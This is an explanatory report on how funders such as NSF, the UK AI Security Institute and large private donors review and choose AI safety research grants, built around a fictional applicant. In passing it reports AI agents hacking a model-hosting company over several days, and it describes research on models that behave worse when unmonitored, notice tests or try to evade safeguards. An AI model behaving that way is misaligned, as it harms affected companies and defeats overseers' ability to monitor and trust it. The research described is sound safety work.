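# Expert panel review at government and foundation funders of AI safety research

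## What a review panel is and who funds AI safety research

Expert panel review is a way of choosing which research to fund. A funder recruits specialists to score research proposals and usually brings them together to discuss and rank the proposals. Public science agencies in many countries choose much of their research this way. Some funders of AI safety research do the same, while others rely on a single grantmaker who investigates a possible grant and effectively decides it on their own judgement, with or without advice.

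AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it is alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, includes two related aims in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, which are avoiding harmful side effects and keeping systems under human oversight. Other safety researchers try to understand the internal workings of a trained model (interpretability), or build safeguards that would hold even if a model tried to get around them (control). Making an AI system better at its job does not usually count as safety research. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), in its call for safety proposals *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), excluded projects in which safety would improve mainly as a by-product of higher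 accuracy.

### Why outsiders find the research hard to judge

Reviewers of a malaria drug trial know that success would mean fewer people falling ill. Success is harder to define in AI safety research, because researchers mostly work on harms that have not happened yet, often from systems that nobody has built. AISI warns that methods which work on today's models may fail on more capable ones, so even a clean result may not hold for later models. Some harm has already occurred. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving, the largest private funder in the field, mentions a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI's AI agents. Reviewers can check theories against such events, but there are still few of them.

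Laboratory results are also hard to check. According to NSF, proving that a system is safe for every possible input may be "difficult, if not impossible". Researchers will often have to show safety on data from realistic but pessimistic conditions, which won't cover conditions that nobody thought to include. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, wants research on overseeing AI in settings where people cannot directly tell whether its output is correct or safe. It also warns applicants against proposing a new test of AI behaviour without a credible argument that the test measures the right thing and would still do so once developers started training their systems to pass it.

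Specialists disagree about which problems deserve the money. AISI publishes statements from the expert advisers to its Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research, and they emphasise different approaches. The computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln stress provable guarantees, while the psychologist Marcelo Mattar looks to cognitive science. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, says that a great deal of research is still needed just to make the objectives concrete. Funders also differ on what counts as AI safety research. NSF's 2023 call excluded work on defending AI systems against attackers, but one goal of *AI Forge*, a newer programme that NSF runs with the US defence research agency DARPA, is adversarial robustness, which largely consists of such work.

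The record since 2005 suggests that research priorities have not settled. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a dataset of 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, traces 18 research directions. A handful became part of mainstream AI research, and work on several others died down. This is weak evidence of disagreement, because work can die down when researchers solve the problem, lose interest or run out of money.

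A machine learning professor with no background in safety can judge whether a proposed experiment is feasible, whether the team can carry it out and whether the budget makes sense. The professor will have more trouble judging whether success would make anyone safer, because that depends on how one thinks AI is likely to go wrong. Two well-qualified reviewers can give the same proposal very different scores just because they disagree about this.

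### One proposal, from call to final report

Suppose Lena Brandt, a fictional computer scientist, wants £400,000 over two years to study whether language models behave worse when their input suggests that nobody is monitoring them. Any funder must take roughly the same steps before and after paying her, even if one person completes most of them in an afternoon.

A funder first decides what to ask for, usually in a call, a public document that sets out the topics, the size of the grants and who may apply. Staff usually write it, within limits that donors or ministers set. If the call asks for mathematical proofs, Brandt's experiments are excluded before any reviewer reads the proposal. Some funders issue no call. Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a survey of the field by the online grantmaking platform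 Manifund. With such a funder, it matters first whether a grantmaker has heard of Brandt.

If a call fits her project, Brandt may begin with an expression of interest, a short first application that the funder uses to decide who may submit a full one. Staff usually do this screening, checking eligibility and often quality, though software may now do some of it. Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's call for founders of new safety organisations, automatically filters out submissions that are unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI or appear to be AI-generated.

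An external reviewer is someone the funder does not employ, and an expert who sends in a written opinion without joining a panel meeting provides an ad hoc review. Reviewers score proposals against criteria. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five for the first stage: relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use, and whether the team and its budget are likely to deliver. The choice of reviewers also matters. At a public agency, reviewers are normally chosen by a programme officer, an employee who also weighs their advice and recommends which proposals to fund. An officer who sends Brandt's proposal to two people who run similar experiments will probably get more favourable reviews than one who sends it to two theorists who accept only proof.

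A panel then meets to discuss some or all of the proposals. Under triage, the funder decides some proposals on their written reviews alone. When the panel does discuss a proposal, a confident advocate or critic can change the outcome, so the chair and whoever speaks first gain some power over the decision. A funder that skips the meeting avoids this but loses the chance for reviewers to correct each other's mistakes.

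After the reviews, someone must decide which proposals to fund, and a favourable review is rarely enough. According to Manifund, reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications in a $1 million round that the website grantmaking.ai finished in July 2026, and 33 projects received money, so at least 58 endorsed projects did not. Whoever makes the final decision has discretion, meaning the freedom to fund or decline a proposal whatever its scores. The decision may rest with the panel, a programme officer, a director or a donor, and Brandt may never learn which of them turned her down.

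Funders keep some control over a grant after awarding it. AISI pays Alignment Project researchers monthly in arrears, and only after they report on agreed milestones. NSF asks for annual reports and delays later funding when they do not arrive. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants mainly to reduce the risk that AI poses to human survival, withdrew a recommendation because it objected to the recipient's public statements. Its donors then declined to pay the rest of the grant. Outside reviewers seldom take part in these decisions, so even when a panel selects the grants, the funder's own staff normally monitor them.

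### From panel to single grantmaker

Funders differ in how much authority they give their review panels. At one end of the range, the panel ranks the proposals and staff fund them in that order until the money runs out. Panels with that much authority are hard to find in AI safety. The Alignment Project comes fairly close, since an independent panel assesses the full applications, but each of the project's partner funders may also score them by its own criteria before anyone makes a final decision.

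More commonly, the panel advises an officer. At NSF, a programme officer considers the reviews and then makes a recommendation to a more senior official. A funder can give reviewers even less influence by having its staff consult outside reviewers without committing to follow a ranking. Schmidt Sciences says that its staff and external reviewers evaluate proposals "holistically", which leaves plenty of room for judgement.

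In a committee of fund managers, the people who run the fund also vote on applications, and they may have no outside reviewers. The closest example in AI safety was the Long-Term Future Fund, a donor-supported fund with a small group of part-time managers, which closed in August 2026. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has one full-time head and two part-time advisers.

Letting a single grantmaker decide is the furthest from panel review. Manifund gives budgets to people it calls regrantors, who choose projects independently. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 22 of them, with 331 grants worth $5.1 million in total. Coefficient Giving comes close to this model, but a typical grant there needs active approval from one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

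Most funders with something called a panel use it for advice, so the difference between panels and individual discretion is one of degree. The Survival and Flourishing Fund combines the two. Its committee of part-time recommenders, twelve in 2026, advises two wealthy donors. The fund also gives around 40 people budgets of $400,000 to $500,000 each, from which they can approve quick grants. Anyone who receives one of these grants is guaranteed a place in the next committee round. According to Manifund, over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had already received one.

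Even insiders can be wrong about who makes the decisions. In 2026 the same fund asked a group of nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. The company that runs the fund later said that the group had no decision-making power, and that it had wrongly described the group in earlier messages as able to approve or veto grants. An applicant can better judge how much a panel matters by asking how often the final decision-maker departs from its advice.

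### Who pays for the field

No official body publishes a total for AI safety funding. The best recent substitute is Manifund's bulletin, last updated on November 1, 2026. Its entries for individual funders add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, though the 2026 figure is partly a forecast. By those figures, private giving will more than triple from 2025 to 2026.

The table lists the funders whose methods are clearest, starting with those closest to panel review. The figures for Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund come from Manifund, and the other private funders reported their own. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* is the official record of the Alignment Project's £27 million, of which £5.6 million came from OpenAI.

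| Funder | Nearest design | One recent figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Panel assesses, partner funders may add their own scores | £27m for the Alignment Project (February 2026) |
| National Science Foundation (US) | Panel advises a programme officer | $20m planned for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (2023 and 2024) |
| Schmidt Sciences | Staff consult outside reviewers | About $20m expected in 2026 |
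| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Committee recommends, donors decide | $64m in 2026 |
| Coefficient Giving | One grantmaker and one further approval | Over $1bn expected in 2026 |
| Manifund's regrantors | One grantmaker | $2.0m in the 2025 cycle |

Four large private funders are harder to classify. Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, to give $250 million in 2026. It expects $200 million from Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises wealthy donors, and $100 million each from the Macroscopic and Astralis foundations. The OpenAI Foundation has no application route for safety work, and the other three find most of their grants themselves. Staff clearly control the first steps at all four, but it is less clear who makes the final decisions.

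All of these numbers are rough. They overstate research funding partly because some money appears twice, as when Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes its own grants. Some of the money has nothing to do with AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $34 million went to AI in 2025, but Manifund's table counts the fund's whole budget. A good deal of the money pays for policy work, training and new organisations rather than research. On the other hand, the totals leave out government programmes, the safety teams inside AI companies, and computing power that the chipmaker NVIDIA has promised to UK researchers and values at $250 million over five years. Manifund also runs Trace, a larger database of individual grants, but AI assigns most of its subject labels, and the staff estimate totals for funders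 that do not report them.

None of these corrections would change the proportions much. Coefficient Giving and the four funders that are hard to classify account for nearly 90% of the expected 2026 total, and all five find their grants mainly through their own staff. Panels handle far smaller sums. NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years on its safety programme, while Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical safety, security and building the field in August 2026 alone.

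## The US National Science Foundation and its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme

Safe Learning-Enabled Systems was a small programme by NSF's standards. The agency planned to spend $20 million on it over two years, and it now invests over $700 million a year in AI as a whole, according to *Super Intelligence*, NSF's overview of its AI work. But NSF judged the programme's proposals through merit review, its ordinary system, and published the rules, so outsiders can follow a safety proposal through most of the process. NSF used "learning-enabled system" to mean anything with machine learning built into it, such as a self-driving car or a tool that helps doctors make decisions.

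### What applicants had to propose

NSF issued the call in February 2023 and set two deadlines, in May 2023 and January 2024, with $10 million for each round. Researchers could apply for a "foundation" project of up to $800,000 over three years, or a "synergy" project of up to $1.5 million over four. NSF expected to fund up to five foundation projects and four synergy projects per round, which would use the full $10 million if every grant were the maximum size.

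Only US universities and nonprofit research organisations could apply, which ruled out companies and independent researchers. Each person could join only one proposal per deadline. Every applicant had to write a full proposal, with a project description of up to 15 pages, because NSF did not ask for expressions of interest first.

NSF's reviewers judge proposals in every field on intellectual merit (the potential to advance knowledge) and broader impacts (the potential to benefit society). Officially, a proposal has to satisfy both criteria, but in a staff survey presented by the National Science Board (2026), NSF's governing body, 61% of respondents said they gave more weight to intellectual merit, and about a third weighted the two equally. This weighting could hurt a safety project whose main appeal is preventing harm.

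For this programme NSF added four more criteria: components, rationale, safety plan and validation. Suppose a team wants to make a warehouse robot safe around people. It would first describe the robot's learned components, such as the vision system that spots people, and justify using them. In the rationale, it would explain in plain language what "safe" means for the whole robot (perhaps that it never touches anyone) and why that matters. In the safety plan, the team would list the conditions under which the robot meets that definition, such as good lighting, and describe a technique for measuring how far it does so. For validation, the team would show that this technique works, using simulations, prototypes and real systems. Synergy projects had to include experiments on an actual learning-enabled system. NSF returned without review any proposal that lacked a section on any of the four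 criteria.

Lena Brandt, the fictional computer scientist who studies whether language models behave worse when they seem to be unmonitored, would have struggled with this call even from an American university. She wants to find out whether a problem exists, while NSF wanted a precise safety property and a way to establish how far a system has it. NSF did count "competently achieving unintended objectives" as undesirable behaviour, and it accepted experimental evidence as well as proof. Brandt could have recast her study as a test of how much a model's behaviour changes when signs of monitoring disappear, but she would then have had to specify the range of inputs over which her result holds, which is hard for a chatbot that accepts any text.

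### Who chose the projects and what the donors could see

A programme officer at NSF picked the reviewers for each proposal, usually three to ten people from outside the agency. They could send ad hoc reviews, sit on a panel or do both. Applicants could suggest reviewers and name people they would rather avoid, though the officer did not have to follow these suggestions. Each reviewer normally gave a rating and written comments. The officer then recommended to the division director whether to fund the proposal. If the director approved an award, a grants office checked its finances and legal terms before committing any money. NSF sent every applicant the reviews, without the reviewers' names, and an explanation of the decision.

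NSF ran the programme with two philanthropic partners, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) and Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF to pass on to researchers. If this was part of the planned $20 million, the donors covered a quarter of the programme.

Coefficient Giving normally relies on its own staff to pick grants, but here it left the choice to NSF. Under NSF's rules, the two partners could only observe the review. They could see the proposals, the panel summaries and the reviews with names removed, but NSF made the awards. The partners' employees could not take part in any proposal, even by writing a letter of support. After the awards, NSF gave the partners information from the grantees' annual and final reports.

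The donors could still influence the programme's design, since NSF said the programme built on the three organisations' joint goals. This may have mattered more than a vote on individual proposals, because the call determined which proposals reviewers would see. NSF keeps reviews confidential, so other outsiders cannot check how often its officers followed the reviewers' advice.

### What the programme funded

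In the first round, NSF funded 11 projects, two more than it had planned, for a total of $10.9 million. The table groups them by main topic, based on NSF's one-paragraph summaries, though some would fit in more than one row. Reinforcement learning, in the second row, means training a system by rewarding it for good results.

| Main topic | Awards | Institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, vehicles and other autonomous machines | 4 | Princeton; Illinois with South Carolina; Virginia; Nebraska with Augusta |
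| Safe reinforcement learning and control | 3 | Michigan with Arizona State and Ohio State; Pennsylvania; Pennsylvania with Berkeley |
| Generative AI | 2 | Harvard; UCLA with Illinois |
| Power systems | 1 | Virginia Tech with Berkeley |
| Detecting unfamiliar data | 1 | Wisconsin-Madison |

The Virginia team planned to stress-test self-driving software with rare but realistic traffic situations, then improve the software so the same failures would not recur. Princeton's researchers wanted to build a supervisor that watches a robot and intervenes when the robot is about to do something unsafe. Harvard's researchers aimed to develop ways of deploying generative AI with mathematical assurances about its behaviour.

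Robotics was more prominent than the table suggests. Both University of Pennsylvania awards in the second row involved members of its GRASP robotics laboratory. Mallon (2023) reported in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* that Nikolai Matni and George Pappas developed one of the smaller foundation projects, and in a companion article that their colleague Dinesh Jayaraman contributed to one of the larger synergy projects. Counting these two awards and the power grid project, at least seven of the 11 awards went to work on physical systems or to teams that included robotics researchers.

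The second round is less well documented. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), the record of a meeting of the programme's grantees, confirms that NSF selected projects in both 2023 and 2024. CPS-VO, a website for researchers who combine software with physical machinery, lists one project that was not among the first 11. It combines learning methods that build an explicit model of their surroundings with methods that do not. One project is not enough to classify the round by topic, but the workshop report describes most of the programme's investigators as coming from control theory (steering machines), cyber-physical systems (connecting software to physical equipment) or formal methods (proving that software meets a specification). The second round was therefore probably similar to the first.

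### Why robots and vehicles did well

The criteria suited this kind of work. An engineer can state precisely that a drone must not hit the ceiling, list the wind speeds for which the claim should hold and then fly the drone to check. Defining a safe chatbot answer in advance is much harder. According to the workshop report, safety in chatbots and clinical tools is "less well-defined" than in robotics and depends more on context. NSF also excluded research on defending against attackers, which ruled out most work on jailbreaks, inputs that bypass a language model's safeguards.

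NSF's call also mentioned methods for inspecting and interpreting the internal logic of trained models, but said only that safety may require them "in some instances". None of NSF's 11 summaries mentions such work, while six refer to guarantees, assurances or verification. Both generative AI projects are among those six, so even the teams working on language models proposed something close to a control theorist's idea of safety.

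The criteria may not be the whole explanation. NSF issued the call three months after the release of ChatGPT, when far fewer academics worked on large language models, so perhaps hardly anyone proposed to interpret them or test them for deception. The officers may also have chosen reviewers who preferred proofs. It is impossible to separate these effects because NSF publishes neither the rejected proposals nor the reviewers' names. Still, the wording of the call alone was enough to discourage a researcher like Brandt from applying.

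### What the grantees concluded

In February 2025, the computer scientist Rajeev Alur organised a workshop for the grantees at the University of Pennsylvania. He and his colleagues also invited other researchers to broaden the discussion. The participants did not settle on a definition of safety. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI*, some took it to mean that a system stays out of forbidden states, such as a car exceeding the speed limit. Others took it to mean that a system withstands attackers, or that people can understand what it does and why. The participants agreed that the harm from an action depends on its context. For example, a robot that spills water is a nuisance in a laboratory but more dangerous in the home of someone who needs care.

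Participants described several limits of provable guarantees. Formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system has some property, becomes impractical for large systems. It also often fails for properties that depend on meaning, because nobody can write them as equations. Statistical guarantees are easier to obtain, but they can miss rare events and depend on assumptions about future inputs. Participants thought it was difficult to prove any strong limits on the behaviour of large language models. Some worried that a system designed around exaggerated worst cases could become so cautious that it was less safe.

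They wanted a broader research programme than the one that had funded their work. It would bring experts in formal methods together with people who build large models, study learning theory or research how humans use AI. One of the four working groups covered only attacks and defences, which NSF had excluded in 2023. That group also recommended more interpretability research but warned that existing studies are sometimes limited to toy examples.

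The participants argued that government should pay for this research because companies find it hard to make money from safety. Many participants would benefit from such funding, so their recommendation is weak evidence that the funding is needed. Their technical criticisms are more convincing because many of the grantees had built their careers on the methods they criticised.

### Fewer reviews and more discretion

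NSF has since given its programme officers more control over merit review. It announced the main changes in *Updates to Merit Review Processes*, a memo to staff dated December 1, 2025, and most took effect within a week.

| Step | Earlier rule | Rule since December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of reviews | Three, unless the officer justified an exception in writing | Two |
| Reviews by NSF staff | Did not replace a required outside review | One may replace an outside review in rare cases |
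| Triage | Officers could decline low-scoring proposals without panel discussion | Officers can also recommend awards this way |
| Panellists' requests to discuss a triaged proposal | Allowed | No longer allowed |
| Panel summaries | No general limit of a few sentences | Usually three to five sentences |

An officer may use an internal review only after failing to get two outside reviews. The reviewer must know the subject and have no conflict of interest, and can be the officer handling the proposal. In an unusual case, then, an officer could apparently recommend an award based on one outside review and their own, with no panel discussion. *The Week of Dec 22 2025* (2025), a science policy newsletter from the American Institute of Physics, described the new minimum as one outside reviewer, but this applies only when the officer has tried and failed to get a second.

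NSF made these changes after a 43-day government shutdown left it with cancelled panels and a backlog of proposals. It had to commit as much of its 2026 budget as possible by September 30, with far fewer staff. In February 2026 its chief management officer, Micah Cheatham, told the National Science Board that staffing was at 65% of its level a year earlier (Cobb, 2026, *NSB Receives Update on NSF Restructuring and Changes to Merit Review*). Most of those who left had resigned under a voluntary government scheme.

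In the memo, NSF's leadership also made a broader case for discretion, writing that programme officers generally know enough to make a recommendation without the usual three reviews. They added that the changes had grown out of a staff survey and that outside reviewers were increasingly hard to recruit. Publicly, NSF (2025) presented the changes as a way to reach decisions faster while keeping the process rigorous.

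Critics replied that NSF might become worse at picking the best proposals, according to McKenzie (2026), in *FYI science policy briefs*. Some also suspected a political motive, AIP reported. One programme officer welcomed the flexibility, especially for proposals that do not meet basic criteria, but did not want two reviews to become the norm, according to Briefly's *NSF softens grant-review rules to cope with backlog*, a digest of news coverage. The grants office at Monmouth University warned its researchers that fewer outside opinions and stricter screening would make weak first drafts harder to rescue, and advised them to align proposals with NSF's priorities.

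The backlog was real, and NSF probably could not have cleared it with a third fewer staff and the old procedures. But a temporary backlog does not justify a permanent change, and NSF set no end date for the two-review minimum. With two reviews, one harsh reviewer accounts for half of the average score instead of a third. This matters more in AI safety than in a settled field, because an officer who picks two reviewers with the same view of how AI might go wrong may never hear an opposing one. However, officers can still ask for more reviews, and the critics had no data on how the new minimum would affect the quality of awards.

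The National Science Board published its own proposals on December 17, 2025, after a review begun in 2023. It wanted to keep the two standard criteria but define them better, and to rename broader impacts "societal benefits". It also called for more transparency, wider participation and a closer fit between NSF's awards and its strategy. The Consortium of Social Science Associations pointed out in *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report* that some of this conflicts with the new rules. The Board wanted more detailed reviews, particularly on broader impacts, but NSF had just cut most panel summaries to a few sentences and told officers that panels need not comment on each criterion.

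Cheatham said in February that the Board's report would inform further reforms. According to Cobb, the first would revise the conflict-of-interest rules, because NSF has trouble finding reviewers in small research communities and fast-moving technologies. In AI safety, which is both small and fast-moving, looser rules would give officers more reviewers to choose from, though some would know the applicants well.

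In September 2026 Brian Stone, NSF's acting head, wrote that merit review was still the "gold standard" but that NSF would try other methods alongside it. His main idea, in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone, 2026), was a "Golden Ticket", which would let a single reviewer champion an exceptional proposal that a panel might reject. This would give one outside expert some of the freedom that a single grantmaker has. NSF also plans to try distributed review, in which applicants typically review each other's proposals, and to expand short applications with quick decisions. Stone announced these as experiments, and NSF has yet to publish results.

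### Political approval of grants

Programme officers have gained discretion over reviews, but their recommendations now need approval at a higher level. In 2023 an award went from the officer to the division director and then to the grants office. The 2025 memo adds a final sign-off by NSF's Chief Science Officer before an award reaches the grants office. NSF mentioned this step in a passage about conference grants and described it as an existing requirement meant to comply with Executive Order 14332, President Trump's 2025 order on oversight of federal grants. Later that month NSF reorganised so that the heads of its research directorates also report to the Chief Science Officer, according to AERA's *NSF Unveils Reorganization and Updates to Merit Review Criteria* (2026).

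In May 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget proposed government-wide rules that would give political appointees the final say on research grants (Vergano 2026, *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say*). The rules would also let agencies end active grants at any time if their priorities changed (van Deelen 2026, *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*). By late July the public had submitted nearly 500,000 comments (Song 2026, *How Trump’s “America First” Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out*).

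NSF had drafted matching changes to its own rules, which would have made grants easier to cancel and restricted spending on publication costs. It received more than 3,200 comments, many of them objecting that the White House had not finished its own rule. In November, Knott (2026) reported in *NSF Walks Back Changes to Grant Rules* that NSF had dropped those provisions. NSF will reconsider them once the White House rule is final, but Congress has barred the budget office from further action on that rule until December 11, 2026.

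The Chief Science Officer's sign-off came from the earlier executive order, so NSF's retreat should not affect it. Officials above the programme officer could always reject a recommendation, but this order directs them to check whether a grant fits the administration's aims, which expert reviewers have no special ability to judge. A strong panel score may not help an AI safety proposal much if the administration comes to see the research as an obstacle to AI development.

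### What NSF funds now

NSF has archived Safe Learning-Enabled Systems and takes no new proposals for it, though four-year grants from the second round could run into 2028. NSF's closest current programme is AI Forge, which it runs with DARPA. According to DARPA (2026), the idea for AI Forge came from the White House's AI Action Plan, which called for a programme on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness.

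All three topics fit most definitions of AI safety research. On control, NSF wants tools that can show a model's behaviour is bounded and open to audit, and groundwork for keeping people in charge of more capable systems. But the programme's purpose is national security. Officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies and representatives of leading AI companies helped to identify 15 research problems, which the programme will revisit every six months.

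In AI Forge, a forum of universities, companies and government bodies will select, fund and manage the research, and a nonprofit will handle the administration. Companies will therefore help make decisions that NSF's officers and directors made in the earlier programme. This brings in people who know the most advanced models well, but some of them will work for the companies whose models the research is meant to make safer. NSF has not published a procedure for AI Forge as detailed as its 2023 call, so it is unclear how much independent reviewers will contribute.

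DARPA asked researchers to describe what they could offer and received nearly 130 responses. The first funding cycle has closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*, the page where universities join. Neither NSF nor DARPA appears to have announced any awards yet.

AI safety researchers can also apply to NSF's general calls, including more than $1.5 billion in basic research opportunities it released in August 2026. Their proposals then compete with those on many other subjects, and the programme officer has no particular reason to choose reviewers who know the safety literature. NSF plans to issue fewer and broader calls, so another call dedicated to AI safety looks unlikely for now.

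## The UK AI Security Institute's grant schemes

NSF's programme officers rely on outside experts for advice, but AISI employs many experts itself. It has recruited over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to *The Alignment Project*, the website of its largest grant scheme. In that scheme, AISI's researchers read the applications first and rejected most of them.

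AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and was called the AI Safety Institute until early 2025. It has launched three grant schemes since 2024. The Systemic AI Safety Grants came first, followed by the Challenge Fund and then the Alignment Project, the only one devoted to alignment research.

### What the Alignment Project offered

AISI launched the Alignment Project on July 30, 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and foundations. The first partners included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences. Amazon Web Services promised up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Private funders offered companies venture capital.

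Most grants were to be between £50,000 and £1 million, though the partners would consider larger ones. AISI recommended projects of six to 24 months, or four to six months if AISI paid for them directly. Universities, nonprofits and companies in any country could apply, subject to legal and financial checks. The lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host organisation for the length of the grant, which ruled out most PhD students. AISI told applicants in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that independent researchers could also apply and that it would usually pair them with an organisation to handle the money.

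The project's research goals were to stop AI systems from doing things that threaten collective security, even if the systems try to, and to design systems that do not try. AISI's *Our priority research areas* sorts the open questions by discipline, from the most theoretical to the most empirical, so that newcomers can go straight to the questions in their own field. AISI invited people who had never considered alignment before, and it had no preference between theory and experiments.

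Lena Brandt, the fictional researcher, would have found this call much easier to answer than NSF's. Her two-year, £400,000 study of unmonitored language models is within the limits on length and funding. AISI mainly wanted ways to reduce risks, whereas Brandt wants to find out whether a risk exists. But AISI also accepted studies of new threats if applicants could show that the results would be useful.

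### The first cut

Brandt would begin by submitting an expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem and her approach, up to 500 on the results she plans to deliver and when, and up to 200 on the budget. She would also list up to five pieces of relevant work by her team. AISI's staff first checked applicants' eligibility, then passed the expressions of interest to Research Sponsors, the AISI researchers who would later help shortlisted applicants improve their proposals.

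The sponsors judged each application on five criteria. For relevance, Brandt would need a well-defined problem that fits the project's goals. Feasibility depends on whether her methods could answer the question within her time and budget. Innovation would probably be harder, because AISI wanted more than incremental improvements and other researchers already study whether models notice that they are being tested. For actionability, she would have to explain who could use her results, such as a company deciding how closely to monitor its models. The last criterion covers the team's expertise and track record, and whether the budget is reasonable.

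AISI told applicants that they had to pass all five criteria, but did not give a pass mark for any of them. In webinar answers included in the same document, it also said that it evaluated expressions of interest "holistically". Both statements could be true if sponsors rejected anything that clearly failed one criterion and used their overall judgement on the rest. A strict rule would eliminate a highly original idea that may not be feasible, but a sponsor making an overall judgement could let it through.

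The Institute said it would shortlist proposals according to how likely they were to win funding, with no quota. Sponsors were therefore partly predicting what the later panel would approve. This gave them a reason to leave out an idea they thought was excellent if they expected the panel to dislike it.

### Working with a Research Sponsor

AISI assigned each shortlisted applicant a Research Sponsor according to the subject of the proposal. The timetable allowed four weeks for them to work together, although AISI also told applicants that three was typical. Sponsors could help narrow the research question, criticise the methods, point out risks and adjust the budget. They also checked the full application before submission.

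This help is most valuable to newcomers. An economist may prove a theorem about incentives without knowing which assumptions are realistic for a language model, and a sponsor can point out any that are not while there is still time to fix them. At NSF, by contrast, applicants normally see the reviewers' criticisms only after the decision. Having a sponsor also makes a panel less likely to reject a good idea because its author does not know how safety researchers usually present their work.

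The disadvantage is that sponsors gain influence over the research. An applicant who hopes to win up to £1 million has a strong reason to accept a sponsor's suggestions, even doubtful ones. If Brandt's sponsor thinks her experiment should test a particular kind of monitoring, she will probably include it. Applicants with concerns about a sponsor could write to the project's mailbox, but doing so during a competition takes some courage.

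AISI kept sponsors off the final assessment panel to avoid what it called "advocacy bias", a term it did not define. After spending weeks on Brandt's proposal, her sponsor would want it to succeed, and some of its ideas might be the sponsor's own. At a panel meeting, the sponsor could answer objections that would go unanswered for another applicant whose sponsor was absent or less persuasive. Panellists might then choose a weaker proposal because its sponsor argued for it well.

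The rule only covers the final assessment. Sponsors had already decided which expressions of interest went forward, and because AISI matched them to applicants by subject, the same person may well have judged Brandt's expression of interest and then coached her. If she won a grant, she would typically also have monthly calls with her sponsor. A researcher who favours a particular approach could therefore help a project onto the shortlist, improve the proposal and later supervise the work, without voting on it. AISI said it would consider conflicts of interest from the first quality review onwards, but did not say how.

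### The panel and the coalition's funders

The panel reviewed the full proposals and made recommendations, and a selection board then decided which to fund. After the round, AISI described this stage as an assessment by "expert reviewers and a moderation board", which may be different names for the same two groups. AISI does not appear to have named the members of either group. It promised that the panel would be independent of the Research Sponsors, but not of AISI. It is therefore unclear how many of the people who judged the full proposals were external.

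AISI says the project's expert advisers, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, guide its direction and research focus. The instructions to applicants do not give the advisers a vote on individual grants.

A favourable panel review is less decisive because the partner funders can score applications by their own criteria, and their aims and rules differ. Some would support companies, for example, and restrictions on publishing the results could depend on which funder paid. An applicant who had read AISI's five criteria could still not know everything a particular funder would look for.

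The research programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a partner in the Alignment Project, seems to have taken responsibility for Canadian projects. Amii (2026), an AI research institute in Alberta, reported that the programme had funded two projects by Amii researchers, who were among four Canadian researchers whose projects received funding through the Alignment Project. Amii did not explain how the programme chose the projects.

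OpenAI took a different approach with the £5.6 million it contributed in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the money did not influence the selection process but let the project fund more proposals that had already passed review. If so, OpenAI did not use the freedom to apply its own criteria, at least in the first round.

### From 800 applications to 60 grants

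AISI received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Applicants could submit several projects, so there were probably fewer lead applicants than applications. AISI shortlisted 101 applications (about 13%), and the coalition funded 60 of those (59%), or about 7.5% of all applications.

| Stage | Applications remaining | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Expression of interest | Over 800 | |
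| Full proposal | 101 | About 13% |
| Grant | 60 | 59% |

Around 700 applications failed at the first stage and 41 at the second, so about 94% of the unsuccessful applications were rejected before the formal panel met. For most applicants, the Alignment Project's process was closer to review by a funder's own staff than to expert panel review. The staff were specialists, which is an advantage in a field that outsiders find hard to judge. But AISI's researchers also have their own research agenda, and most applicants had only 1,200 words and a list of past work to persuade them.

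The panel may have approved such a large share of the shortlist because the sponsors had predicted its preferences well, or because they had improved the proposals. OpenAI's contribution also helped by paying for projects that would otherwise have missed out. AISI has not published the panel's scores, so it is impossible to say how much each factor mattered.

The 60 projects came from eight countries, according to the UK government. Many of the other 34 applicant countries may have had only one or two applications, and with a success rate of 7.5% most of those countries would then have won nothing, so the result does not prove that reviewers were biased against them. A breakdown of applications by country would help settle the question, but AISI does not seem to have released one.

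The grants cover a much wider range of subjects than NSF's awards. AISI picked out three of them as examples:

- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system called Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. One of their questions is what happens when designers choose what a system remembers and what it forgets.
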